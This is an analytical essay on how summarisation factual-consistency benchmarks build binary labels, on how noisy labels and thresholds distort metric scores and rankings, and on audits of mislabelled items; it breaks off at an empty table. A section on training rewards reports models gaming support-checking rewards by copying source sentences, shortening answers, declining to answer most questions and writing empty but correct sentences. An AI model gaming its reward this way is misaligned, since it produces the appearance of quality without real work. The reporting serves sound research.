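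A further reason given in *TRUE* is that earlier correlations mostly compared whole summarisation systems, so they showed whether a metric could rank systems but not whether it could judge a single summary. A developer who wants to filter out unfaithful summaries needs a metric that can judge each one. Finer labels had proved useful in machine translation, but most consistency datasets didn't have them, and *TRUE* argues that text generators in 2022 still made enough mistakes for coarse labels to be more useful. That last argument is weaker now that models make fewer and subtler errors.

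### The conversion rules

| Dataset | What annotators recorded | When a summary counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Every expert gave a 5 |
| FRANK | Error types for each sentence | TRUE: for every sentence, most annotators found no error. SummaC: most annotators found no error in the summary |
| XSumFaith | Intrinsic and extrinsic spans | TRUE: most annotators found no hallucination. SummaC: no hallucination of either type, with no voting rule given |
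| Polytope | Eight error types | SummaC: none of the five "accuracy" errors. AggreFact: the same, but additions and omissions are allowed |
| CLIFF | Words marked as intrinsic error, extrinsic error or world knowledge | AggreFact: no span marked as an error |
| Cao and colleagues | A class for each entity | AggreFact: rule not stated |

AggreFact takes its labels for SummEval, FRANK and XSumFaith from SummaC. The CLIFF rule comes from an overview of conversions by Zhang and colleagues.

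The written rules in SummaC and TRUE don't always show whether their labels match. Their rules for FRANK can give different labels when annotators object to different sentences, but both benchmarks report that 33.2% of its summaries are consistent, so they probably use the same labels. Their rules for SummEval look the same, but SummaC reports that 90.6% of summaries are consistent and TRUE reports 81.6%. SummaC has 1,700 SummEval summaries and TRUE has 1,600. If SummaC's set includes all of TRUE's, the extra 100 summaries can't explain the gap, and at least 130 or so of the shared summaries must have different labels. Perhaps SummaC's code accepted a summary when most of the experts gave it a 5, but that is a guess.

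Most items in LLM-AggreFact are single sentences, but its CNN/DM items are whole summaries, which average 3.3 sentences in the multi-sentence set that Zhang and colleagues used. Several of its other datasets had a class for partly supported claims. These claims were relabelled "unsupported" in the merge, so a claim with one wrong detail has the same label as one that is entirely invented.

#### Leaving something out

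Suppose a summary says only that Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge, leaving out the cracks that the article mentions. A Polytope annotator could mark an omission, which would make the summary inconsistent in SummaC even though the article supports every word of it. Only 6.6% of Polytope's summaries count as consistent in SummaC. Tang and colleagues decided that additions, omissions and duplications are unrelated to factual consistency, and stopped counting them as errors.

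AggreFact's decision not to count omissions as errors seems to have changed which metric does best on Polytope. QuestEval, a question-answering metric, checks the summary's content against the article, but it also asks questions about the article and looks for answers in the summary, so it penalises omissions. On SummaC's version of Polytope, QuestEval had the highest balanced accuracy, 70.3%, while DAE and the two versions of the SummaC metric scored between 62% and 63%. On AggreFact's version, QuestEval scored 68.7% on summaries by older systems, while the other three scored between 78% and 80%. The tests aren't identical, because the second set leaves out 184 summaries by newer systems and uses different thresholds. Still, a metric that penalises omissions would be expected to lose its advantage when omissions no longer count as errors.

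### One summary through four conversions

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo read this summary of the bridge article:

> Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge. The bridge crosses the River Linn.

Ann and Ben notice that the article never mentions the river, but Cleo doesn't. The label depends on the protocol and the conversion:

| Protocol and conversion | What they record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith, original rule | Ann and Ben mark the river, Cleo marks nothing | Consistent, because the marks are not unanimous |
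| XSumFaith in TRUE | The same marks | Inconsistent, because two of three found a hallucination |
| SummEval | Ann and Ben give a 4, Cleo gives a 5 | Inconsistent, because not everyone gave a 5 |
| CLIFF in AggreFact | Ann and Ben find the river on Wikipedia and mark "world knowledge" | Consistent, because nobody marked an error |

The first two rows use identical annotations. In the other rows, the annotators noticed the same things but filled in a different form.

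### Where true additions end up

The CLIFF label in the last row is an inference. CLIFF treats world knowledge as separate from errors, so a summary that contains world knowledge but no errors should count as consistent, though neither Tang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say so directly.

It is less clear how AggreFact labels the "factual hallucinations" of Cao and colleagues, such as Juncker's title. Tang and colleagues list the class but don't explain how they converted it, and Zhang and colleagues leave this dataset out of their overview. A summary with Juncker's title would be inconsistent under a source-only definition, but consistent if AggreFact treats the title as it appears to treat CLIFF's world knowledge.

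Many labels could depend on whether the merged benchmark counts true but unsupported additions as errors, since almost half of the unsupported entities in Cao and colleagues' dataset were true. That dataset supplies 239 of the 558 items in AggreFact's test set of XSum summaries by newer systems, and CLIFF supplies another 150. About 70% of the set therefore comes from protocols that kept true additions separate from errors. LLM-AggreFact uses the same test split. If a metric rejects Juncker's title, a developer can't tell from the papers whether the benchmark will count the rejection as a mistake.

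SummaC explicitly treats all extrinsic hallucinations in XSumFaith as inconsistent, which Laban and colleagues justify by pointing out that most of them were false. This is an odd reason when the label is about whether the source supports the summary, since an unsupported addition is unfaithful even if it is true. The reason is also weaker for recent models, whose additions are false far less often than those of the 2020 summarisers.

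Converting labels in the other direction, from whole summaries to smaller units, requires guesswork. Cao and colleagues wanted labels for individual entities in XSumFaith, which has truth judgments only for whole summaries. They counted every entity in a true summary as factual. In a false summary, they counted an entity as non-factual if it was inside an extrinsic span. But annotators had often marked an entire summary as one span, including correct names. Cao and colleagues removed any entity in these spans that also appeared in the article, but still describe the converted data as noisy.

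### Summaries with two different labels

FRANK and XSumFaith contain some of the same summaries, so their labels can be compared directly. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from AggreFact, they found 100 summaries with different labels in different datasets. Of these conflicts, 98 were between FRANK and XSumFaith, and the other two were between FRANK and SummEval.

Tang and colleagues don't give the number of duplicates, but it was probably about 1,000, because FRANK has 250 XSum summaries from each of four systems and AggreFact's final counts list none of them under FRANK. With 98 conflicts, the two datasets would disagree on about 10% of the shared summaries. That is more serious than it sounds, because most XSum summaries in these datasets are inconsistent, so two sets of labels would often match by chance. If each dataset had labelled 100 of the 1,000 summaries consistent, for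 example, 98 conflicts would mean that both had given that label to only 51 of the same summaries.

Tang and colleagues settled all 100 conflicts using their own judgment. They don't report how many labels they changed in each direction or how often they agreed with each other. This only helped with summaries that two teams had labelled, because a doubtful label in a single dataset stayed unchanged if there was no second label to conflict with it.

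The two datasets also differ in the types of error they record. Tang and colleagues mapped the error types to a common scheme, which separates intrinsic from extrinsic errors and errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates (mainly verbs). The resulting distributions looked "dramatically different", especially for extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors.

The translation caused part of this difference. For example, Tang and colleagues translated FRANK's "entity error" class as extrinsic noun-phrase error. "Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks" would be an entity error because it names the mayor instead of the engineers, so it would become extrinsic in the translation. An XSumFaith annotator would call it intrinsic because the mayor appears in the article. FRANK also has no equivalent of the XSumFaith spans that cover a whole sentence.

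Tang and colleagues inspected 30 inconsistent summaries from each of three datasets and judged more than 90% of the translations correct, though FRANK's were the least accurate. They also found errors that the original annotators had called intrinsic but they would have called extrinsic, or the reverse, so better translation rules would not remove all the disagreement. The binary conflicts are a separate problem because they don't depend on the error types.

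### How the voting rule changes the share of consistent summaries

In XSumFaith's original results, between 21% and 27% of each system's summaries are faithful. In both SummaC and TRUE, only 10.2% of the dataset is consistent. Laban and colleagues write that generators stay consistent in 20–30% of cases but list 10.2% in their table, and they don't comment on the difference.

Different voting rules can account for this gap. Under the unanimity rule of Maynez and colleagues, about 585 of the 2,500 summaries (23.4%) are faithful, where the 2,500 include the journalists' references. TRUE takes a majority vote on whether a summary contains any hallucination, which leaves about 255 consistent summaries.

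A majority rule can only lower the number, because if all three annotators marked the same word, all three also rejected the summary. It can't lower the number below the count of summaries that nobody marked. The XSumFaith totals suggest that this count includes 131 machine summaries, plus an unknown number of references, so 255 is within the possible range. For the rule to explain the whole gap, there must be about 330 summaries in which at least two annotators marked something but no word received three marks. That seems plausible, since two annotators may notice an error that the third misses, and people who agree that a summary is wrong may mark different words. The annotation files would show whether there are that many.

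One rule counts an error only if three people find the same one, and the other requires two people to object for any reason, so neither percentage is the true rate of faithful summaries.

### What a cut-off discards

Ratings lose more information than yes-or-no votes when they become binary. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, show how much with DialSummEval, a dataset of dialogue summaries that three annotators rated for consistency from 1 to 5. They made the ratings binary with SummaC's procedure, under which only a summary with straight 5s is consistent. They also measured how often each model accepted summaries with different average ratings. Two of the models, both long superseded, gave these results:

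| Average human rating | Accepted by GPT-4 | Accepted by PaLM2-Bison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 | 2% | 25% |
| 1.5–2.0 | 6% | 35% |
| 2.0–2.5 | 7% | 56% |
| 2.5–3.0 | 25% | 79% |
| 3.0–3.5 | 46% | 94% |
| 3.5–4.0 | 54% | 97% |
| 4.0–4.5 | 81% | 98% |
| 4.5–5.0 | 88% | 96% |

GPT-4 accepted more summaries as the ratings rose, and accepted about half of those rated between 3 and 4. The binary label has no intermediate value. A summary rated 4, 4 and 5 is labelled inconsistent, just like one rated 1, 1 and 1, so accepting either lowers GPT-4's score by the same amount.

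The threshold at which a model accepts a summary as consistent therefore has a large effect on its balanced accuracy. The verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM2-Bison correlated about equally well with the average ratings, at 0.58 and 0.57. But GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 68.4% and PaLM2-Bison's was 55.6%, because PaLM2-Bison accepted most of the summaries with middling ratings.

An average of 4 can also come from three annotators who each gave a 4 for the same small mistake, or from two who gave a 5 and a third who found a serious error and gave a 2. In the first case the question is how serious the error is, but in the second the annotators disagree about whether there is one. SummaC's rule labels both summaries inconsistent, which is probably right, but a developer who sees only the label can't tell the two cases apart.

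Laban, Kryściński and colleagues conclude that the rating scale is the problem, because the difference between one score and the next is unclear. They would rather ask annotators whether a summary contains any inconsistency. Nobody then has to choose a cut-off score later, though each annotator must still decide whether a borderline case counts as inconsistent.

### How thresholds hide differences between protocols

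Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset, as Laban and colleagues do, lets a metric adapt to each protocol.

Suppose a metric scores paraphrases of the bridge article at 0.9, true additions such as the river at 0.6, and false statements at 0.2. One dataset counts true additions as errors, so tuning sets its threshold at 0.75. Another accepts them, so tuning sets its threshold at 0.4. The metric then matches every label in both datasets, even though they label the river sentence differently. With a single threshold, it would misclassify the river sentence in one of them.

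Tang and colleagues tune even more finely in their main comparison, with a separate threshold for each dataset and each of three generations of summarisers. The area under the ROC curve, which *TRUE* reports separately for each dataset, hides the same differences because it doesn't depend on any one threshold. A language-model judge that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust for each dataset.

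LLM-AggreFact uses one fixed threshold, the midpoint of a metric's scoring range, because its makers wanted metrics that work on new tasks without tuning. *MiniCheck* also reports results with a tuned threshold for each dataset, which gives a direct comparison of average balanced accuracy:

| Metric | Fixed threshold | Tuned per dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
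| DAE | 64.9 | 68.5 | 3.6 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |

SummaC-Conv, the trained version of the SummaC metric, moves from last to third among these six. On the XSum part of the benchmark, its score rises from 54.5%, which is close to chance, to 69.7%.

Differences between protocols are only one possible reason for such gains. The midpoint may be a bad threshold for SummaC-Conv on any data. Summary style matters too. Tang and colleagues found that every metric they tuned needed a higher average threshold for CNN/DM than for XSum. They point out that XSum summaries reword the article more, so even the correct ones get lower scores. MiniCheck-FT5's small gain doesn't show that the protocols agree, because many metrics give scores close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold then changes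 few verdicts.

Threshold tuning can also backfire when a dataset is small. AggreFact has only 34 Polytope test summaries by the newest group of systems, and metrics scored anywhere from 17.6% to 97.1% on them. All of these scores are multiples of 1/34, so the summaries probably all have the same label. If so, balanced accuracy measures only how often a metric predicts that label, and a slightly wrong threshold can sharply lower the score.

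### What merging is good for

Despite these problems, merged benchmarks have exposed weaknesses that testing on a single dataset would have missed. FactCC-CLS, a classifier trained on artificial errors, had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on the dataset its own developers had labelled, but only 57.6% on XSumFaith and 59.4% on FRANK, both part of SummaC.

Merging nine datasets also gave Tang and colleagues enough summaries to group them by the age of the system that wrote them. About 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries came from systems older than the first Transformer summarisers. On average, metrics' balanced accuracy was roughly ten points lower on summaries by the newest systems than on these older ones. A single score for the whole collection would mostly have measured how well metrics catch mistakes that newer systems no longer make.

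*TRUE* also argues that using many datasets reduces the influence of any one team's annotation quality. This is true of careless mistakes, which differ from team to team, but averaging over datasets also mixes their different definitions of consistency. SummaC's overall score weights its six datasets equally, so a sixth of it depends on labels from Polytope, where omissions count as inconsistencies.

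LLM-AggreFact seems to be the most widely used of the four in recent work. *Verify with Caution* (2025) relied on its labels, and Zhang and colleagues used it in 2026, by which time it also included the RAGTruth dataset. *Thomson* (2026) lists 1,250 XSumFaith items, the same number as in SummaC's test split, so they may come from there. LLM-AggreFact also contains some of the older label conversions. Of the 1,017 CNN/DM summaries that Zhang and colleagues took from it, 399 are from SummEval, with binary labels that date back to SummaC in 2021.

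## How wrong labels change a metric's score and rank

Wrong labels distort a metric's score, but they don't always change how metrics rank. If a metric's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, its score moves towards 50%. If this is true of every metric compared, each score's distance from 50% shrinks by the same proportion, and the best metric should still come first. But a metric that makes the same mistakes as the labels gains on the others and can overtake a better one.

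### Label errors that are independent of the metric

Let $p_1$ be the share of truly positive items among those labelled positive, and $p_0$ the share of truly positive items among those labelled negative. Perfect labels have $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$.

Suppose that, among truly positive items, the metric accepts the wrongly labelled ones as often as the correctly labelled ones, and that the same holds among truly negative items. The label errors are then independent of the metric, given the true label. If the metric accepts a share $a$ of truly positive items and a share $b$ of truly negative ones, its true balanced accuracy is

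$$\text{BA}_{\text{true}} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The items labelled positive are a mixture of both kinds, so the metric accepts a share $p_1 a + (1-p_1)b$ of them. It accepts a share $p_0 a + (1-p_0)b$ of the items labelled negative. The difference between these shares is $(p_1-p_0)(a-b)$, which takes the place of $a-b$ in the measured score:

$$\text{BA}_{\text{measured}} - \frac{1}{2} = (p_1 - p_0)\left(\text{BA}_{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

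With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, the factor is 0.8. A metric with a true balanced accuracy of 90% is 40 points above chance, so with the noisy labels it scores 32 points above chance, or 82%. A metric with a true balanced accuracy of 70% scores 66%. The factor is the same for every metric, so the ranking doesn't change as long as the factor is positive.

The area under the ROC curve shrinks in the same way. It is the probability that a metric scores a random item labelled positive above a random item labelled negative. With the same $p_1$ and $p_0$, 81% of these pairs are labelled correctly, 1% have their labels swapped, and 18% contain two items of the same true class, which the metric ranks in either order with equal probability. A metric with a true area of 0.9 therefore has a measured area of 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82.

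Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove both results in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They also show that, of all the weighted sums of a metric's two error rates, only those with equal weights, as in balanced accuracy, keep this simple relation to the true score under any mixture of label errors.

Plain accuracy can reverse an order that balanced accuracy preserves. Suppose half of 1,000 sentences are supported, and annotators miss 30% of the unsupported ones but never flag a supported one. A strict metric accepts 90% of supported and 10% of unsupported sentences, while a lenient metric accepts 98% and 20%:

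| Metric | True accuracy, plain or balanced | Measured plain accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90.0% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Lenient | 89.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When annotators miss an error, plain accuracy counts a lenient metric as correct for accepting it. Macro-F1, which Cheng and colleagues used to choose judges for the FACTS leaderboard, doesn't have the same protection as balanced accuracy.

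The formula also implies that if the errors are independent of the metric's scores, the threshold with the highest expected balanced accuracy on the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. When a metric is trained on noisy labels, whether the noise changes the best solution depends on the loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the best solution stays the same if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the loss for a score and the loss for its negative always add up to the same constant. The common logistic loss isn't symmetric, so minimising it on noisy labels can produce a different metric than minimising it on true labels.

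### Class balance and the highest possible score

A perfect metric has a true balanced accuracy of 100%, so its expected measured score is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_0)$. This is a ceiling for every metric whose mistakes are independent of the labels'. It depends on how often annotators err, but also on how common each class is:

| Truly supported | Annotators' errors | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | A true 90% measures | Ceiling |
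|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% of each class | 0.950 | 0.050 | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 5% of each class | 0.994 | 0.321 | 76.9% | 83.6% |
| 90% | Miss 30% of unsupported items | 0.968 | 0 | 88.7% | 98.4% |
| 90% | Flag 5% of supported items | 1 | 0.310 | 77.6% | 84.5% |

Of the 1,000 sentences in the second row, 900 are supported and 100 are not. Annotators label 95% of each group correctly, so they wrongly flag 45 supported sentences as unsupported and correctly flag 95 unsupported ones. Almost a third of the 140 flagged sentences are therefore supported.

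The last two rows have errors in only one direction, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls one-sided noise. Missing 30% of the unsupported sentences lowers the 90% metric's score by little more than a point, but wrongly flagging 5% of the supported ones lowers it by more than 12. The unsupported class is small, so false alarms make up a large share of it, while missed errors are only a small share of the much larger supported class. In a dataset like XSumFaith, where only about 10% of summaries count as consistent in the merged benchmarks, missed errors would lower the score more than false alarms.

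A metric could therefore score 77% on one dataset and 86% on another without being any worse at the first. A benchmark on which no metric scores above 84% might have no room for improvement. A score well above the ceiling suggests that some of the metric's errors match errors in the labels.

### Telling two close metrics apart

Random label errors shrink the expected gap between two metrics but not the sampling error. Suppose two metrics disagree on 10% of the items in a balanced benchmark, and the better one is correct on 60% of those, so it leads by 2 percentage points of accuracy. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, the expected lead falls to 1.6 points. The benchmark then needs about 1,500 items, instead of about 960, for the expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

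In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisily labelled items give as much information about a single classifier's performance as one perfectly labelled item. They assumed that the rate of label errors is known and that the labeller and classifier err independently. The number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates, so a large benchmark with some random errors may be a better use of an annotation budget than a small one with none.

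When two metrics give the same verdict on an item, a wrong label changes both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A 2-point lead can therefore be real even when 10% of the labels are wrong. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle the time and memory needs of code, tested the effect by corrupting 15% of its labels 400 times and comparing 45 pairs of models. Treating the models as if they had been scored against separate sets of label errors overstated the uncertainty about the gap by a factor of two to three.

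### When the metric and the labels share mistakes

Wrong labels can change the order of two metrics only on items where the metrics disagree. If 10% of all labels are wrong and every wrong label favours the same metric, the gap in plain accuracy can move by up to 20 points. Lam and Stork derived bounds on a classifier's true error rate for cases where its mistakes may depend on the labeller's. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give an example in which 6% of labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could then have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a filter with a true error rate of 1.0%, the range is 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter might look better.

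They also ranked 17 spam filters twice, once using careful labels and once using labels from web volunteers, who were wrong about 7% of the time. The only difference between the rankings was that two pairs of neighbouring filters swapped places, probably because the volunteers' errors had little in common with those of any particular filter.

It can be hard to tell from a benchmark whether a model shares the labels' errors. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second labeller disagreed with the benchmark's label on 37 of 1,065 items. A small model's answers differed from the benchmark's labels on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the rest. The disputed items may have been hard for everyone. But if about a third of the disputed labels were wrong, a model whose mistakes were independent of the label errors would show similar disagreement rates.

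There is a stronger reason to expect dependence when an annotation protocol causes the label errors, because the rule that produces them often tests the same property as the metric. In XSumFaith's "+Fact." column, for example, the wrong labels fall on supported but false summaries, which a metric that checks only support also accepts. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about averaging. If annotators overlook one bad sentence in a good summary, a metric can rank first by accepting that sentence too.

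*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes class-conditional noise, which depends only on an item's true class, from instance-dependent noise, which also depends on the item itself. Protocol errors are instance-dependent. They can change a metric's rank when the metric responds to the same feature as the protocol, such as sentence length. Instance dependence alone wouldn't change the ranking, because long sentences could have more label errors without favouring a metric that handles all lengths equally well.

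### A thousand sentences

An example with 1,000 summary sentences shows how much wrong labels can change a metric's score and rank. Metric A accepts exactly the sentences that the source supports, and metric B accepts exactly the sentences that are true. Under "partial check" in the table, annotators label every supported sentence factual and check the truth of only the unsupported ones. "Source-only" labels record whether the source supports a sentence, but a reader takes them to record whether it is true.

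| Sentences | Number | Metric A | Metric B | True factuality | Partial check | Source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 700 | Accepts | Accepts | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Supported and false | 50 | Accepts | Rejects | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Unsupported and true | 100 | Rejects | Accepts | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Unsupported and false | 150 | Rejects | Rejects | Negative | Negative | Negative |

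"The Old Bridge opened in 1931" would be one of the 50, and "The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn" one of the 100. These counts give the following balanced accuracies:

| Labels | A: positives accepted | A: negatives rejected | A's score | B: positives accepted | B: negatives rejected | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factuality | 700/800 | 150/200 | 81.3% | 800/800 | 200/200 | 100% |
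| Partial check | 750/850 | 150/150 | 94.1% | 800/850 | 150/150 | 97.1% |
| Source-only | 750/750 | 250/250 | 100% | 700/750 | 150/250 | 76.7% |

The partial check cuts B's lead from almost 19 points to 3, and the source-only labels put A ahead by 23. The source-only labels are all correct as faithfulness labels, and A measures faithfulness better than B, so the problem in the last row is target mismatch.

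The noise formula correctly predicts B's scores. B's verdict depends only on whether a sentence is true, so it is independent of the label errors, and B scores exactly the ceiling. The formula's predictions for A are much too low. For the partial check, where $p_1 = 800/850$ and $p_0 = 0$, it predicts 79.4%, but A scores 94.1%. For the source-only labels, it predicts 66.7%, but A scores 100%. The formula assumes that A accepts false sentences at the same rate whether their labels are right or wrong, but A accepts all 50 false sentences that the partial check mislabels and none of the 150 that it labels correctly.

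### How many false sources it takes

If everything in the sources is true, the partial check labels every sentence correctly. The next table keeps 750 supported sentences, 100 unsupported but true ones and 150 unsupported and false ones. Only the number of supported sentences that are false changes. B's true score and A's score on the source-only labels are always 100%.

| Supported sentences that are false | A's true score | A's score, partial check | B's score, partial check | B's score, source-only |
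|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 25 (3.3%) | 86.8% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| 50 (6.7%) | 81.3% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| 100 (13.3%) | 73.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 73.3% |
| 150 (20%) | 67.9% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 70.0% |

The 3.3% row uses the share of Wikipedia facts in which Semnani and colleagues confirmed a contradiction, though that isn't quite an error rate. At that level the ranking is still right, but A's score is more than 7 points too high. Under the partial check, A's score is 94.1% in every row because the check's labels can't show when a source is false.

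Under the partial check, the order reverses when supported but false sentences outnumber unsupported but true ones. A and B disagree only on these two groups, and the partial check labels both positive, so it counts A as correct on the first group and B as correct on the second. In a field where summaries rarely add outside facts, a few bad sources could be enough to reverse the order. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences were unsupported but true, 11 supported but false ones would put A ahead. With source-only labels, a single sentence of either kind reverses the order.

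Metric B is unrealistically good, since real fact-checking metrics make mistakes. Suppose metric C accepts 90% of true sentences and 10% of false ones, regardless of the source. Its true balanced accuracy is 90%. In the original example, with 50 supported but false sentences, C is almost 9 points better than A, but the partial check gives C 87.6% and A 94.1%. C is the better metric once 14 of the 750 supported sentences (about 2%) are false. However, its score under the partial check can't exceed 90%, so it can never overtake A on these labels. For realistic metrics, the wrong order can therefore appear at a much lower share of false sentences than the 13.3% in the table.

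*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) introduces FaithConflict, a set of documents that assert false or harmful claims, and reports that models become less faithful to such documents as the models' general quality rises. It traces the effect to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A model that replaces a false claim with a true one scores lower on metric A and higher on metric B. Benchmarks built on reliable documents contain few such cases, so developers who test only on them have little reason to notice which kind of metric they are using.

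### Using the metric as a training reward

In reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward, a model writes several answers, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the scorer makes mistakes. Their central quantity is

$$J = \text{share of good answers accepted} - \text{share of bad answers accepted}$$

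$J$ is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy, $J = 2 \times \text{BA} - 1$, so a metric with a true balanced accuracy of 90% has a $J$ of 0.8. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, training eliminates bad answers if the reward's $J$ is positive and makes them dominate if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, mistakes in the reward slow learning but don't change its end point. When they trained a small model to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward, the turning point was at $J = 0$, as predicted.

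The theory applies to each prompt separately, so metric A's overall $J$ of 0.625 against the truth in the 1,000-sentence example does not make it safe for every prompt. If the bridge article gives 1931 and the model might write either 1931 or 1913, metric A accepts 1913 and rejects 1931. For that choice $J$ is −1, and training pushes the model towards the false year.

Training with A could still improve the model overall. If it led the model to write only supported sentences, in the same mixture as before, the share of false sentences would fall from 20% to 6.7%. The reward would then be 100% and could not guide further training. The model would also have stopped making true additions.

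In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a maths test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though another model collapsed with 30% flipped. In another study, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that triggered a rule about the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

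Averages can hide such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models using software tests that accepted some faulty programs and found no overall harm. Yet in one run, close to half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

For a metric that checks support, copying is an easy way to get a high score. Pham and colleagues write the reward as

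$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of sentences that the model copies, $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that the checker finds supported, and $s_a$ is the same share for sentences that the model writes itself. Human labels for one dataset put these at about 98% and 88%, so every 10 points of extra copying would raise the reward by about one point without any better writing. In the run where answers shrank to 14 words, the share that contained the expected short answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Penalising copying only moved the problem, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

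Pham and colleagues' own solution gives no credit for copied sentences, or for sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone. This worked better than the penalties but would still reward a paraphrase of a false source. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem with using a hallucination detector to reward each sentence of a model's reasoning. The model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the training needed an extra penalty for them.

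Combining metrics helps if they make different mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that training on one metric's preferences sometimes lowered a model's factuality score, while keeping only the summary pairs on which two metrics agreed raised it for every model they tried. If two metrics each prefer the worse summary in 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are wrong on only 6% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, the filter removes nothing and the error rate stays at 20%. Ye and colleagues used metrics that compare a summary with its source for both training and evaluation, so neither step would catch a falsehood that the summary repeats from its source. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

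Training can also avoid imperfect metrics by using questions whose answers are known. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, generated short question-answering tasks that are easy to verify without human labels, and trained models on them to follow the context. This deals with label noise, but still rewards models for agreeing with the context.

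## What re-annotation found

Rechecking every label in a benchmark would cost about as much as labelling it the first time, so auditors usually have language models judge the items, and people review only those where a model disagrees with the recorded label. Three audits published between 2023 and 2025 used this method, and each found many wrong labels. However, they reviewed different kinds of disagreement, which strongly affected which errors they could find.

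### How the audits chose what to check

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), Laban and colleagues tested language models and older metrics on the AggreFact summaries written by newer systems. None reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. To see whether this was partly due to wrong labels, they took the 101 summaries that were labelled consistent but GPT-4 had classified as inconsistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanation for each one and accepted it if it identified at least one real error, even if it also raised a false objection.

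A reviewer can quickly check a model's explanation of why a summary is inconsistent. If the summary says the mayor found the cracks in a bridge and the model objects that engineers found them, the reviewer can confirm this from one line of the article. Laban and colleagues point out that explanations don't save work when a model calls a summary consistent, because the reviewer then has to check the whole summary. They didn't review summaries that were labelled inconsistent but that GPT-4 had accepted.

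*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* covers disagreements in both directions. Nahum and colleagues drew 160 items from each of four datasets in *TRUE*: XSumFaith, BEGIN (dialogue replies based on Wikipedia), VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia) and PAWS (paraphrases). They ran every item through GPT-4 and PaLM2 with four prompts, then averaged the probabilities to get a verdict and a confidence level.

Two of the paper's authors then relabelled the items where this verdict differed from the recorded label. They worked independently, without seeing the label or the verdict, and then discussed their disagreements, which raised their kappa from 0.49 to 0.85. In 69% of the changes, an annotator switched from accepting a text to rejecting it, usually because the other had noticed an error.

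The largest of the three audits is by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They sampled the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three other benchmarks: SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that require several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (complex sources such as financial tables). They first had a language model remove statements that nobody could verify out of context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They also balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 items. The review had three steps:

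1. Four language models judged each item and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the label on about 40% of the items.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and justified. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these items with the model's explanation. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

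When neither reviewer found anything debatable, the item counted as mislabelled if both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both judged it wrong. All other items counted as ambiguous. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they rechecked many of the rest to separate real ambiguity from their own mistakes.

### How many labels were wrong

The counts for the four *TRUE* datasets follow from the published percentages:

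| Data | Items reviewed | Wrong labels | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
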